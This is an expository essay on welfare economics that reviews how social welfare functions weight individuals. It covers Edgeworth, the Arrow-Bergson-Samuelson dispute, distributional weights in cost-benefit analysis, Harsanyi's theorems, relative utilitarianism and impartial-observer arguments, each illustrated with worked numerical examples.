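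The paper contrasts these weights with the economist Francis Edgeworth's 1881 proposal. People can't perceive very small differences, so we can measure a person's utility in *just noticeable differences*, the smallest changes that the person can detect. Edgeworth thought that each of these should count equally, whoever experiences it, which the paper calls "one person one vote". For example, two stairs may make no noticeable difference to someone who walks easily but a large one to someone in a wheelchair, which is a reason to give the person in the wheelchair the parking space by the door.

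It also offers a theorem in support. Suppose two allocations differ only in what one person gets. The paper assumes that society should prefer one of them exactly when that person does, and notice no difference when that person notices none. A change that is just noticeable to any individual is then just noticeable to society. Each just noticeable improvement therefore raises social welfare by the same amount, whoever receives it. Adding up these steps gives the social ranking, at least among allocations that are whole numbers of steps apart.

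Under this assumption, people who make finer distinctions get more of what they can distinguish. In the paper's counterexample, a connoisseur and someone who knows little about wine are to share two bottles, one excellent and one ordinary. The connoisseur notices many more steps in quality between the bottles and so gets the better one. But the connoisseur probably acquired this sensitivity by drinking good wine in the past, and it seems unfair that earlier luck should give someone a larger claim now.

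### The dispute with Arrow

Arrow argued in 1951 that his impossibility theorem ruled out Bergson's function unless the function was dictatorial or compared people's utilities. The resulting controversy lasted more than fifty years, according to *The Death of Welfare Economics*. Samuelson guessed that Bergson never won a Nobel Prize because non-specialists came to believe that Arrow had proved the function could not exist.

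Samuelson first defended the Bergson-Samuelson function by arguing that Arrow's theorem concerns a rule that has to work for many possible sets of preferences, whereas Bergson needed a ranking only for the preferences people actually have. In 1976 Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, and separately Robert Parks, answered by proving a version of the theorem for a single set of preferences. They concluded that a Bergson-Samuelson function must either compare utilities or follow one person's preferences.

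Their proofs depend on an assumption called *neutrality*: if each person ranks a against b in the same way as c against d, then society must too. Samuelson attacked this with an example in which person 1 has all 100 chocolates, and we think it would be better if one of them went to person 2. Person 1 prefers the original division, and person 2 prefers the new one. Their preferences would be the same if all 100 went to person 2, so neutrality implies that this would be an improvement too. Neutrality prevents a rule from depending on how much each person has or how much changes hands, so it is hardly surprising that one person ends up as dictator.

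Bergson and Samuelson did not commit themselves to neutrality by claiming to use only *ordinal* information, meaning how each person ranks the allocations. Parks took this claim to mean that a fixed W must give the same ranking after any rescaling of people's utilities. Fleurbaey and Mongin identify this as the mistake. Bergson and Samuelson always let W change along with the utilities, just as U₁ + U₂ became √V₁ + U₂ above. This keeps the ranking of allocations fixed without requiring neutrality.

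They also give an example of a function that uses only ordinal information and has no dictator, based on a sketch by Samuelson and work by Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler. The function assigns each person the fraction of society's total goods that he or she would consider exactly as good as what he or she gets. It then ranks allocations by the smallest of these fractions.

Suppose there are 10 loaves of bread and 10 bottles of wine. Ann likes a loaf and a bottle equally, while for Ben a bottle is as good as three loaves. If they split everything equally, both fractions are 0.5. If Ann gets 6 loaves and Ben gets the rest, Ann's fraction is 6/20 = 0.3 and Ben's is 34/40 = 0.85. The rule prefers the equal split, because 0.5 is more than 0.3. Ben would rather have the second allocation, so he is not a dictator. Ann is not a dictator either, because the rule also prefers the equal split to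 giving her everything. Calculating these fractions does not require comparing how much Ann and Ben enjoy bread.

This rule violates the *independence* condition in Arrow's original theorem, which requires the social ranking of two options to depend only on how people rank those two. Under this rule, the ranking also depends on what people think of various fractions of the total. Arrow defended independence with an example in which a fire destroys all the wine. He thought that people who used to prefer wine should not then get extra bread, since tastes for unattainable things should not affect the choice among attainable ones. Fleurbaey and Mongin reply that even if he is right, this does not show that tastes for other allocations are irrelevant when we compare two allocations of bread *and* wine.

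Fleurbaey and Mongin conclude that the theorems do not undermine Bergson-Samuelson functions, though they criticize how Samuelson defended them. He rejected neutrality but continued to praise independence, which plays much the same role in Arrow's proof. In 1983 Arrow agreed that the functions exist. But Fleurbaey and Mongin also think the functions were useless for policy as long as nobody specified their shape.

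This success does not remove the need to compare people either. The rule for Ann and Ben compares shares of resources instead of amounts of satisfaction, and someone has to decide that this is the right comparison. It may well be the wrong one if Ben needs twice as much food as Ann because of an illness.

### Whose ethical judgement?

Lange expected an agency such as Congress to choose the weights, and thought that in a democracy the agency would have to reflect the majority's values. In *What is the general Welfare?*, Manski (2025) argues that a democracy has no planner outside society, and that its political process need not maximise any welfare function. Economists who study policy therefore have to guess at one, and Manski worries that their guesses are often far from what people value. He also criticises tax research that assigns weights to people in the name of "society's concerns for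 fairness", as if some external moral philosopher had chosen them.

Manski instead proposes including people's ethical views in their utilities. A person's utility can depend on how equal society is as well as on what that person gets, and researchers can learn about such preferences by asking people in surveys to choose between hypothetical policies.

This can change which policy is best, as in this simplified version of one of Manski's examples. A planner can offer a treatment to a fraction f of the population, and it is worth 1 unit of utility on average to each person who is offered it. Everyone also dislikes unequal access, which lowers each person's utility by 3f(1 − f), a loss that is greatest when half the population has access. Average utility therefore changes by f − 3f(1 − f), which is positive only if f is above 2/3. If there is enough treatment for 80 per cent of people, the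 planner should offer it to all 80 per cent, but if there is enough for only half, the planner should offer it to nobody.

One worry about this approach is that people do not always wish others well. Manski accepts that some people want more inequality or favour discrimination, and his framework can include those preferences too. Quoting Fleurbaey, he notes that economists usually leave out feelings about others so that what someone receives does not depend on other people's goodwill or hostility.

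Even if surveys could tell us every person's utility function, we would still have to decide how to combine them. Manski's examples use an unweighted sum of utilities that are assumed to be comparable. Asking people how they would combine utilities doesn't solve this problem, because they will disagree and someone must then decide how much each answer counts.

### Weights in cost-benefit analysis

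Governments face this problem in practice when they compare a project's benefits with its costs. The simplest method adds up everyone's gains and losses in money. This treats an extra pound as equally valuable whoever receives it, so it implicitly uses Negishi weights. *Distributional weights* are multipliers that correct for this by giving a pound more weight when it goes to someone poorer.

The usual formula follows from the social value of extra income, W₁ × m₁. Assume that everyone has the same social significance and that marginal utility falls with income at a constant rate, so that a 1 per cent higher income means roughly η per cent lower marginal utility. The number η (eta) is the *elasticity* of marginal utility. Compared with a pound for someone on a chosen reference income, such as the median, a pound for someone else then has the weight

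(reference income / person's income)^η.

With a reference income of £30,000 and an elasticity of 1, a pound counts double for a household on £15,000 and half for a household on £60,000.

The result can depend heavily on η. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*, part of the British government's guidance on appraising projects, lists values of 1.0, 1.3 and 1.5 from different sources. The choice among them can determine, for example, whether social welfare rises when a project gives £500 to a household on £60,000 and takes £100 from a household on £15,000.

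| Elasticity | Weight at £15,000 | Weight at £60,000 | Weighted net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no weighting) | 1 | 1 | +£400 |
| 1.0 | 2 | 0.5 | +£50 |
| 1.3 | 2.46 | 0.41 | −£43 |
| 1.5 | 2.83 | 0.35 | −£106 |

The project passes with the lowest of the three estimates and fails with the other two. HM Treasury uses 1.0 in this guidance to set the discount rate for future costs and benefits. The same number can also be used to weight costs and benefits among people today because future generations, if they are richer, are in a similar position to richer people today.

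Estimates of η supply only the marginal utilities, so the weights also rest on the ethical assumption that everyone's utility has equal social significance. A prioritarian, who gives extra importance to people with low welfare, would want the weights to fall faster as income rises. Because the weights are slopes, they are reliable only for small changes. If a project doubles a poor household's income, each further pound is worth less to that household than the one before, so applying the initial weight to the whole gain would overstate the benefit.

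Governments can also care who gains for reasons largely unrelated to income. Dunton (2026), in *Treasury unveils streamlined Green Book guidance*, reports that a new edition of the Green Book includes changes designed to spread investment more evenly between regions, after concerns that the earlier guidance favoured London and the South East. Income weights would help a poorer region only insofar as its residents have lower incomes, because households with the same income get the same weight wherever they live.

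## Can expected-utility theory say what the weights should be?

Bergson and Samuelson left the form of a social welfare function to whoever makes the ethical judgement. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi (1955) argued that the theory of choice under risk largely determines this form, because it implies that social welfare is a weighted sum of individual utilities. This *aggregation theorem* is separate from Harsanyi's impartial-observer argument, since it does not assume that anyone is ignorant of who they are.

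The utilities in the theorem are *von Neumann-Morgenstern (vNM) utilities*, which measure preferences through choices between gambles. Suppose someone likes bananas best, apples second and coconuts least, and we assign a banana utility 1 and a coconut utility 0. If the person is indifferent between an apple for certain and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of a banana and a 40 per cent chance of a coconut, then an apple has utility 0.6. The person prefers whichever gamble has the higher *expected utility*, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability.

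Such numbers exist for anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms:

- **Completeness:** given any two gambles, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** if A is better than B, it stays better when we mix the same chance of C into both.
- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, then B is worse than some gamble between A and C, and better than some other gamble between them.

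The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem assumes that each person's preferences and society's preferences satisfy these axioms, and that society respects unanimity about gambles. The last condition extends the Pareto principle to gambles and requires society to be indifferent between two gambles whenever everyone is.

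Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, prove the theorem for two people, Ann and Bob, who are dividing fruit. Both like bananas best and coconuts least. An apple has utility 0.6 for Ann, and a strawberry has utility 0.5 for Bob. Social utility is 1 when both get bananas and 0 when both get coconuts. The problem is to find the social utility when Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a strawberry.

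1. Compare two ways of using a coin. One gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry on heads, and coconuts to both on tails. The other gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut on heads, and Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry on tails. Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut either way, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. Both are indifferent, so society must be too.
2. The two gambles therefore have the same expected social utility. Since a pair of coconuts counts for 0, the apple and strawberry together are worth the apple alone (with a coconut for Bob) plus the strawberry alone (with a coconut for Ann).
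3. As long as Bob gets a coconut, society has to follow Ann's preferences. She is indifferent between an apple and a 60 per cent chance of a banana. If a banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob has social utility w, then an apple for Ann and a coconut for Bob has 0.6w.
4. By the same reasoning, a strawberry for Bob and a coconut for Ann has 0.5v, where v is the social utility of a banana for Bob and a coconut for Ann. The answer is 0.6w + 0.5v.

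Here w and v are the weights. Applying the same steps to a pair of bananas shows that w + v = 1, and unanimity makes both positive, but the premises imply nothing more about them. A society that sets w at 0.9 and v at 0.1 satisfies every premise, and so does one that sets both at 0.5.

The proof assumes that any outcome for Ann can occur together with any outcome for Bob, an assumption Harsanyi did not state in 1955. Other proofs do without it, but then the weights may not be unique. For instance, if Ann and Bob agree about every gamble, it makes no difference how we divide the weight between them.

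d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, point out a more important gap, which Sen had noticed earlier. The theorem applies to one set of preferences at a time. If Ann's taste in fruit changed, society could double her weight relative to Bob's without violating any premise. So the theorem shows that a reasonable social ranking looks like a weighted sum, but it does not supply a rule for choosing the weights when preferences change.

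### Fair chances and near-unanimity

Some people reject the premises. d'Aspremont and Gevers discuss economist Peter Diamond's 1967 example, in which a benefit is worth 1 unit of utility to either of two identical twins. The pairs below show each twin's utility.

| Policy | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Give it to the first twin | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Toss a coin for it | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Both get it or neither does | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

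With equal weights, all three policies have an expected social utility of 1. But many people think tossing a coin is fairer than favouring the first twin. This violates the independence axiom for society, which implies that if it does not matter which twin benefits, a coin toss between them cannot be better. Many people also prefer the last policy to the coin toss, because the twins end up equal. This violates unanimity, since each twin has a 50 per cent chance of the benefit under both policies. Step 1 of the proof involves the same comparison, so anyone who cares about equality for its own sake has a reason to reject that step.

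Small departures from unanimity still leave society's utility function close to a weighted sum. Suppose a planner uses a weighted sum but adds 2 points to any option that preserves an ancient forest, which nobody else cares about. The planner may then rank an option below another that everyone likes less, but never by more than 2 points. Nascimento (2026), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, proves a general result. If society never rates an option more than ε below another that nobody prefers to it, then society's utility function is always within ε/2 of some weighted sum. In the example, ε is 2, and adding 1 point to the weighted sum for every option gives a function that is always within 1 point of the planner's. The result makes the weighted sum more robust, but it does not determine the weights.

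### A weight means nothing without a unit

Because the unit of vNM utility is arbitrary, we can rescale one person's numbers, but this can still change which option has the larger sum. Suppose a town can build a park, worth 1 to Ann and 0 to Bob, or a library, worth 0 to Ann and 2 to Bob. With equal weights, the library wins by 2 to 1. If we multiply Ann's numbers by ten, the park wins by 10 to 2. Dividing Ann's weight by ten restores the original result.

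We can therefore describe any weighted sum of vNM utilities as an unweighted one by building the weights into the units, so an unweighted sum is not evidence that society treats people equally. This is why Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, accepts that Harsanyi established at most weighted utilitarianism, even though his theorem can be stated with an unweighted sum.

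We can describe the weights without relying on units. If w is 2/3 and v is 1/3 in the fruit example, society will reduce Ann's chance of getting a banana instead of a coconut by 10 percentage points only if this raises Bob's chance by at least 20 points. But whether this exchange rate is biased depends on how much a banana matters to each of them, and their choices between gambles do not show that. Ann might choose the same gambles whether she is starving or only slightly prefers the taste.

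Adding anonymity to the premises does not solve the problem either. d'Aspremont and Gevers show that anonymity, together with a neutrality condition, turns the weighted sum into an unweighted one. But this anonymity applies to utility numbers that someone has already put on a scale. If two people have identical preferences but one person's utilities are scaled to larger numbers, that person has more influence on the result.

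Harsanyi's theorem requires comparing how strongly different people feel, which Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024) call a central limitation in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*. For price changes, they consider judging a policy by its median benefit in money instead of a sum of utilities. This avoids the comparison, but the resulting social preference violates Harsanyi's unanimity condition.

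### Relative utilitarianism

The best-known way to fix the units, *relative utilitarianism*, uses only preferences. It rescales each person's vNM utility so that their worst option has 0 and their best has 1, then adds up the results. In the choice between the park and the library, Ann's utilities become 1 and 0 and Bob's become 0 and 1, whatever scales they started on, so the options tie.

Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, proved that this is the only rule that satisfies a weakened version of Arrow's conditions when people have preferences over lotteries. d'Aspremont and Gevers restate their axioms in terms of utility numbers. Society must satisfy the vNM axioms and the Pareto principle, and it must not matter who holds which preferences or what scale anyone's utility is on. The other axioms are:

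- **Independence of redundant alternatives:** an option is redundant if some lottery over the remaining options is exactly as good for everyone. People's preferences about redundant options do not affect how the remaining options rank.
- **Consistency:** suppose someone who was indifferent between all options acquires preferences, but remains indifferent between two particular options. This must not reverse the social ranking of those two.
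- **Continuity:** a technical condition on what happens as one person's utility for one option gradually changes.

Arrow's independence condition is much stronger, because it excludes information about all other options. Dhillon and Mertens mainly removed the part that prevents society from responding to how intense people's preferences are.

Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, derive relative utilitarianism from simpler axioms. They start with the vNM axioms for society, the Pareto principle and anonymity, and add two conditions about context: preferences about unavailable options do not matter, and removing an available option does not change how the rest are ranked (*menu independence*). No rule satisfies all five conditions, so they require one of the two context conditions only for *comparable* options. An option is comparable to a set of others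 if each person considers it as good as some lottery over that set. The lottery can differ from person to person, so an option is comparable if its utility for each person lies within the range of that person's utilities for the set.

Weakening the condition about unavailable options leaves only the rule that gives each person's worst *possible* option a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1. Dhillon and Mertens use the same rule. Weakening menu independence instead leads to a scale set by each person's worst and best *available* options. Both results require at least 2n + 4 possible options for n people.

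The central step in their proof shows why everyone's range gets equal weight. If, for each person, some option is best for that person and worst for everyone else, an impartial society is indifferent between these options because they differ only in whom they favour. Choosing one of them instead of the option that is worst for everyone raises social welfare by the favoured person's weight multiplied by their range, the distance in utility from their worst option to their best. This product must therefore be the same for everyone, so if we set each range to 1, the weights are equal.

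The symmetry in this argument is between people's preferences. Someone choosing between two flavours of ice cream and someone choosing between life and death can have preferences with exactly the same structure, and the rule then gives their ranges equal weight.

Relative utilitarianism can also change the verdict on ordinary policies. In one of Peitler and Schlag's examples, a monopolist sells to equal numbers of students and adults. If the law allows different prices, students pay $20 and adults pay $35. Otherwise, everyone pays $30. *Consumer surplus*, the amount people would have been willing to pay beyond the price, totals $71,250 with different prices and $82,500 with a single price. But as a share of what each group would gain if the good were free, students' surplus falls from 0.25 to about 0.06 with a single price, while adults' surplus rises only from 0.25 to about 0.33. Relative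 utilitarianism adds these shares, so it favours different prices. It gives a dollar of surplus about six times as much weight for a student as for an adult, because the most a student could gain is about a sixth of what an adult could.

### When an option nobody would choose changes the result

Suppose two people are ordering a shared dinner. Pizza (x) has utility 1 for person 1 and 0 for person 2, and curry (y) has utility 0 for person 1 and 1 for person 2. Both people's utilities already run from 0 to 1, so the dishes tie. The restaurant then adds a peanut dish (z), which has utility 0.5 for person 1 and −9 for person 2, who is allergic to peanuts. Person 2's utilities now run from −9 to 1, so we add 9 to each and divide by 10 to put them back on a scale from 0 to 1.

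| Dish | Person 1 | Person 2, rescaled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza (x) | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Curry (y) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Peanut dish (z) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Pizza now wins by 1.9 to 1, although neither person has changed their mind about pizza or curry. Both prefer pizza to the peanut dish, so nobody would suggest ordering it. Yet adding it to the menu has cut the weight given to person 2's taste for curry to a tenth of what it was. Arrow called this kind of rule "extremely unsatisfactory" in 1951 for this reason.

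Peitler and Schlag reply that context should matter, and borrow an example about five kindergarten children from the economist David Pearce. Four of the children prefer option x to option y because they get 1,001 toys each under x and 1,000 under y. The fifth, who dies under x and is cured under y, prefers y. If we knew only which option each child preferred, x would seem better. But if we also consider possible outcomes in which one of the other four children dies, we can see how little the extra toy matters. Suppose it is worth 0.001 on a scale from 0 for a child's worst outcome to 1 for the best. Then choosing y over x lowers the four children's total by 0.004 and raises the fifth child's score by nearly 1.

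This is a good argument for using information about other outcomes, but it supports only one of their two rules. If the available options set the scale, and x and y are the only ones, each of the four children scores 1 for x and 0 for y, and the toys win by 4 to 1. The children's case therefore supports setting the scale by all possible outcomes, including unavailable ones.

Peitler and Schlag argue that available options can matter too, using Sen's example of a polite guest who leaves the last apple in a bowl but would take an apple if there were two. This example seems less relevant to the dinner, because a second apple lets the guest take one without depriving anyone else, while the peanut dish does not change what it means to order curry.

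Setting the scale by all possible outcomes keeps the ranking the same when the restaurant changes its menu. But person 2's allergy still counts against the curry, because being served peanuts remains possible. Someone also has to decide which outcomes are possible. Peitler and Schlag criticise a related theory for leaving its set of relevant outcomes open, because a planner could justify almost anything by choosing the set, but their own rule has a milder version of the same problem.

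The children's case is convincing because we already think death is about equally bad for each child. In the dinner case, we have no reason to think the two people's worst outcomes are equally bad, so we have no reason to give their ranges equal weight.

### Other ways to fix the units

In *Quantifying Inefficiency*, Gonczarowski and Segev (2026) also use only vNM preferences, but they measure each person's range only over efficient options, including lotteries. Their axioms give a unique measure of how far each option falls short of the best, up to one choice of unit for all cases. Since both people prefer pizza to the peanut dish, the peanut dish is inefficient and is excluded, so pizza and curry tie again. But this depends on person 1's exact tastes. If the peanut dish had utility 1.1 for person 1, slightly more than pizza, it would be efficient. Person 2's range would again be 10, and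 pizza would beat curry by about 1.8 to 1.

Edgeworth's just-noticeable differences avoid the problem, because adding a dish does not change the number of noticeable steps between pizza and curry. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng defends this kind of unit in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*. *Weighted utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the market* adds that people would find it hard to exaggerate their sensitivity, since they would have to detect differences too small for them to notice. But a person's noticeable steps may not match their vNM utilities. Suppose B is halfway between A and C in noticeable steps, but the person prefers B for certain to a fifty-fifty gamble on A or C. Then adding up steps conflicts with Harsanyi's premises, and we have to choose between the two.

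Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, ask when different people's utilities share a unit. They look for a change to the world, such as adding some amount of a good, that raises everyone's utility by the same amount wherever they start. The good need not be physical, so a unit could be a proportional increase in everything people have. When people's preferences over gambles are sufficiently varied, only a few kinds of rule are possible, including Harsanyi's sums, relative utilitarianism and the *Nash social welfare function*, which multiplies together people's gains over some baseline. These rules differ only in their unit, and Caradonna and Raines accept that choosing between units can require further economic or ethical judgements.

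Gustafsson and Kowalczyk discuss a principle that fixes the units by comparing how well off people are. Suppose Ann and Bob are equally badly off with a migraine and equally well off when healthy. If we are impartial, an outcome where Ann is ill and Bob is healthy is as good as one where Bob is ill and Ann is healthy. Since social utility is a sum, curing a migraine must then add the same amount whoever has it. We can set that amount at 1 for both of them, and adding a peanut dish will not change it.

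This approach seems more promising than using people's ranges, because it compares particular conditions directly instead of assuming that everyone's extremes are equally far apart. But it relies on a moral principle and on comparisons between people that expected-utility theory does not supply. Surprisingly, the sum is also impartial only if Ann and Bob take the same attitude to risks to their well-being. Suppose their attitudes differ, so that a cold has utility 0.7 for Ann and 0.5 for Bob on the new scale, even though a cold, like a migraine, would leave them equally badly off. Then the sum is 0.7 if Ann has a cold and Bob has a migraine, but 0.5 if the conditions are reversed.

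### Does vNM utility measure well-being?

Even with common units, a sum of vNM utilities may not be utilitarian. Utilitarians add up well-being, whereas vNM utilities represent choices between gambles. Sen raised this objection in the 1970s, and the economist John Weymark later developed it.

Suppose we can measure well-being separately from vNM utility, and everyone's vNM utility is the square root of their well-being. All of Harsanyi's premises can hold, but adding up the utilities then gives the prioritarian sum of square roots instead of total well-being.

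As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain, the theorem still links the right attitude to inequality between people with the right attitude to risk for a single person. Someone whose utility is the square root of well-being, for example, is cautious, preferring a certain 5 to a fifty-fifty gamble on 10 or 0. If we accept the theorem's premises and treat people impartially, we can give priority to the worse off only to the extent that it is right to be cautious about one's own well-being.

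Harsanyi replied that Sen would choose the same policies as a utilitarian while refusing to call vNM utility a measure of welfare, which he compared to a "camouflage operation". Greaves thinks this missed Sen's point but that there is a better reply. Before decision theory, people could often say which of two lives went better for someone, but the word "well-being" may not have been precise enough to settle *how much* better. Similarly, Greaves says, we can easily tell which of two cubic packages is bigger, but "twice as big" could refer to the length of a side, the area of a face or the volume. If well-being is like this, Harsanyi was entitled to use vNM utility to make the idea precise, and did not confuse it with something else.

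This reply depends on there being no better way to measure well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk consider several alternatives, most of which rely on contestable assumptions. Health economists, for example, ask how many years in good health are worth as much as a longer time with an illness, which assumes that the value of a life is the sum of the value of its years. But we can also compare changes directly, judging, for example, that going from severe to moderate pain is a greater benefit than going from moderate to mild pain. If we can make enough such judgements consistently, they provide a measure of well-being that does not depend on gambles, and Sen's question is a real one.

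The remaining option is to argue that the two measures coincide. *Bernoulli's hypothesis* states that one gamble is better for a person than another exactly when it has higher expected well-being. This would make vNM utility proportional to well-being, apart from the zero point. But it also implies that an even chance of doubling their well-being or losing it all is no worse for someone than keeping what they have, which the philosopher John Broome finds implausible at first sight. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest some indirect support, which is that if impartiality requires everyone to have the same attitude to risk, neutrality stands out as the only symmetrical one. That seems a weak reason to accept the hypothesis, since everyone could also be equally cautious.

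Greaves's defence concerns only the scale of well-being within each person's life. Greaves sets aside the question of how to compare different people's units, so even if the defence succeeds, it does not show that everyone's well-being should have the same weight.

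## Does an equal chance of being anyone justify equal weights?

Harsanyi's impartial-observer argument seems to supply the weights that his aggregation theorem does not specify. If you had an equal chance of being each person, you would have a selfish reason to care equally about what happens to all of them. The argument has two main versions, which differ in whether the imagined observer keeps their own tastes.

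### Vickrey's observer

Vickrey (1945), in *Measuring Marginal Utility By Reactions To Risk*, gave the observer an equal chance of having each person's income, but left the observer's own tastes unchanged. In 1960 he compared this person to a potential immigrant who does not know what income they will have in each country. If the incomes in an economy are x₁, x₂, …, xₙ and u is the observer's vNM utility function for income, the observer's expected utility is

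(1/n)u(x₁) + (1/n)u(x₂) + … + (1/n)u(xₙ).

Every term in this average uses the observer's own utility function u, so observers with different attitudes to risk can rank economies such as (1, 9) and (4, 4) differently. Mongin shows that Vickrey's argument leads to a single shared ranking if everyone has the same vNM preferences over incomes. The economist Prasanta Pattanaik pointed out in 1968 that this assumption is hard to accept, since people's attitudes to risk differ.

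Mongin also doubts that such an observer is impartial. The observer applies one set of tastes to every position, as the judges did in Sen's example about pork and beef.

The problem is easy to miss when the only question is how to divide a fixed total income. If each extra pound adds less utility than the one before, every such observer favours equal incomes, so it doesn't matter whose utility function we use. Mongin suggests that this coincidence helped Vickrey overlook the difference between a person's own preferences and a moral judgement.

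### Harsanyi's observer

Harsanyi (1953), in *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking*, described an impartial judgement as the preference an observer would have in complete ignorance of their own position and the positions of those close to them. In a 1955 footnote, he added that the observer should also have an equal chance of taking on each person's tastes and attitudes. He set out the argument more formally in a 1977 book.

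This observer has to compare being Ann, with Ann's tastes, and getting an apple with being Bob, with Bob's tastes, and getting a strawberry. Economists call preferences of this kind *extended preferences*. We can write (x, j) for being person j in outcome x, and Lₓ for a lottery that gives a 1/n chance of each of (x, 1), (x, 2), …, (x, n). Anyone can carry out the thought experiment, so there are as many possible observers as there are people. Mongin's reconstruction of the argument makes four assumptions:

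- **Rationality under risk:** each observer's preferences over lotteries on these positions satisfy the vNM axioms.
- **Equal chance:** an observer judges x to be morally at least as good as y if and only if the observer finds Lₓ at least as good as Lᵧ.
- **Acceptance:** an observer finds (x, j) at least as good as (y, j) if and only if person j finds x at least as good as y.
- **Uniform extended preferences:** all observers rank the lotteries over positions in the same way.

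The conclusion follows in four steps.

1. Because all observers have the same extended preferences, one vNM utility function v represents the preferences of all of them.
2. The utility of a lottery is its expected utility, so v(Lₓ) = (1/n)v(x, 1) + … + (1/n)v(x, n).
3. By acceptance, v(x, j) ranks outcomes for person j exactly as person j does. We can therefore call it uⱼ(x), a utility function for person j.
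4. By equal chance, the moral ranking of outcomes is the ranking of these lotteries. Moral value is therefore w(x) = (1/n)[u₁(x) + … + uₙ(x)].

The vNM axioms imply that the observer should add up people's utilities. An observer who accepted the equal chances but judged each lottery by its worst result would use maximin instead. The equal-chance assumption implies that each person's utility is multiplied by 1/n. Acceptance ensures that the utilities represent people's own preferences, and uniformity gives everyone the same function w.

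### Equal chances do not fix the units

People can have the same factor 1/n and still differ in influence in some sense. In Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's example, an apple has utility 0.6 for Ann on a scale where a coconut is 0 and a banana is 1. The observer may assign a different utility to being Ann with an apple, depending on where being Ann with a coconut and being Ann with a banana lie on the observer's own scale.

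Suppose the observer assigns a utility of 0.1 to being Ann with a coconut and 0.9 to being Ann with a banana. Being Ann with an apple is then 60 per cent of the way from 0.1 to 0.9, which is 0.58. Suppose the observer also assigns 0.2 to being Bob with a coconut and 0.6 to being Bob with a banana. A strawberry is halfway between them in Bob's preferences, so being Bob with a strawberry gets 0.4. With an equal chance of being Ann with an apple or Bob with a strawberry, the observer's expected utility is the average of 0.58 and 0.4, or 0.49.

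Replacing Ann's coconut with a banana would raise the average by 0.4, while doing the same for Bob would raise it by only 0.2. The observer is as likely to be Bob as Ann, but Ann's preference for bananas over coconuts counts twice as much as Bob's. Hammond (2013) points out in *Extending the Original Position* that if we shrink everyone else's utilities enough, one person's preferences decide every choice in a given finite set, even though the observer has an equal chance of being each person.

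Hammond's solution is to let the observer also choose between different probabilities of being each person. In the example, the observer is indifferent between being Bob with a banana and a lottery with a 5/8 chance of being Ann with a banana and a 3/8 chance of being Ann with a coconut, because both have utility 0.6. Enough choices of this kind determine the relative sizes of Ann's and Bob's units. Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark explain in *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism* that the thought experiment turns comparisons between people into comparisons within one person's preferences.

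This gives equal weights a clear meaning, provided the observer can answer such questions. But the choices do not show whether it is *right* for Ann's banana to count twice as much as Bob's. The observer has to bring that judgement to the thought experiment. (Sen's objection to the aggregation theorem, that vNM utility may not measure well-being, applies here too.)

### Would all impartial observers agree?

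Observers who make different comparisons will reach different moral conclusions. Mongin adapts a fable by La Fontaine in which a banker is rich and worried, while a shoemaker is poor and lighthearted. Each understands the other's life perfectly and would rather have that life, including the other's tastes, than his own. The first three assumptions do not rule this out.

Suppose their town can build either a concert hall, which the banker prefers, or a public garden, which the shoemaker prefers. The table shows how each person might evaluate the options as an observer.

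| Observer and option | Utility of being the banker | Utility of being the shoemaker | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banker judges the hall | 3 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Banker judges the garden | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Shoemaker judges the hall | 9 | 2 | 5.5 |
| Shoemaker judges the garden | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |

Both observers accept that the banker prefers the hall and the shoemaker prefers the garden. Both give themselves an equal chance of being either person. Yet the banker concludes that the town should build the garden, and the shoemaker concludes that it should build the hall. Without uniform extended preferences, we get what Mongin calls the "many impartial observers" theorem. Each observer i has a separate average,

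wᵢ(x) = (1/n)[uᵢ₁(x) + … + uᵢₙ(x)],

where uᵢⱼ is observer i's version of person j's utility.

Harsanyi accepted that the other assumptions do not force observers to agree, but he thought observers would agree if they knew enough psychology. Tastes have causes, such as upbringing and biology. To imagine being the shoemaker, the banker should ask what it would be like to live in the shoemaker's circumstances, shaped by whatever causes the shoemaker's tastes. The laws of psychology determine how much satisfaction that life would give, and these laws are the same whoever is asking.

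A clear advantage of this account is that Harsanyi's observer does not have to become anyone else, and can work out the answer from general knowledge, as a historian might. This avoids the critics' question of whether an observer who takes on all of another person's attitudes is still the one making the judgement.

But Mongin argues that the account shows only that observers would make the same *predictions*. With perfect psychological knowledge, the banker and the shoemaker would both predict which outcome the shoemaker prefers. They might even agree that the shoemaker's desires are more fully satisfied than the banker's without both preferring to be the shoemaker, because someone who values achievement above contentment could still want the banker's life. Everyone can also predict which life each of them would choose, but those choices may still differ.

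Mongin seems right about this. Harsanyi could give up the claim about preferences and say that observers agree about how much satisfaction, or well-being, each life contains. This is more plausible, but the vNM theorem derives a utility function from preferences over lotteries, so it does not justify adding up amounts of well-being measured in some other way. We would need a separate reason to use the expected-value formula. Mongin concludes that people who believe in objective comparisons of well-being would do better to argue for a moral rule directly.

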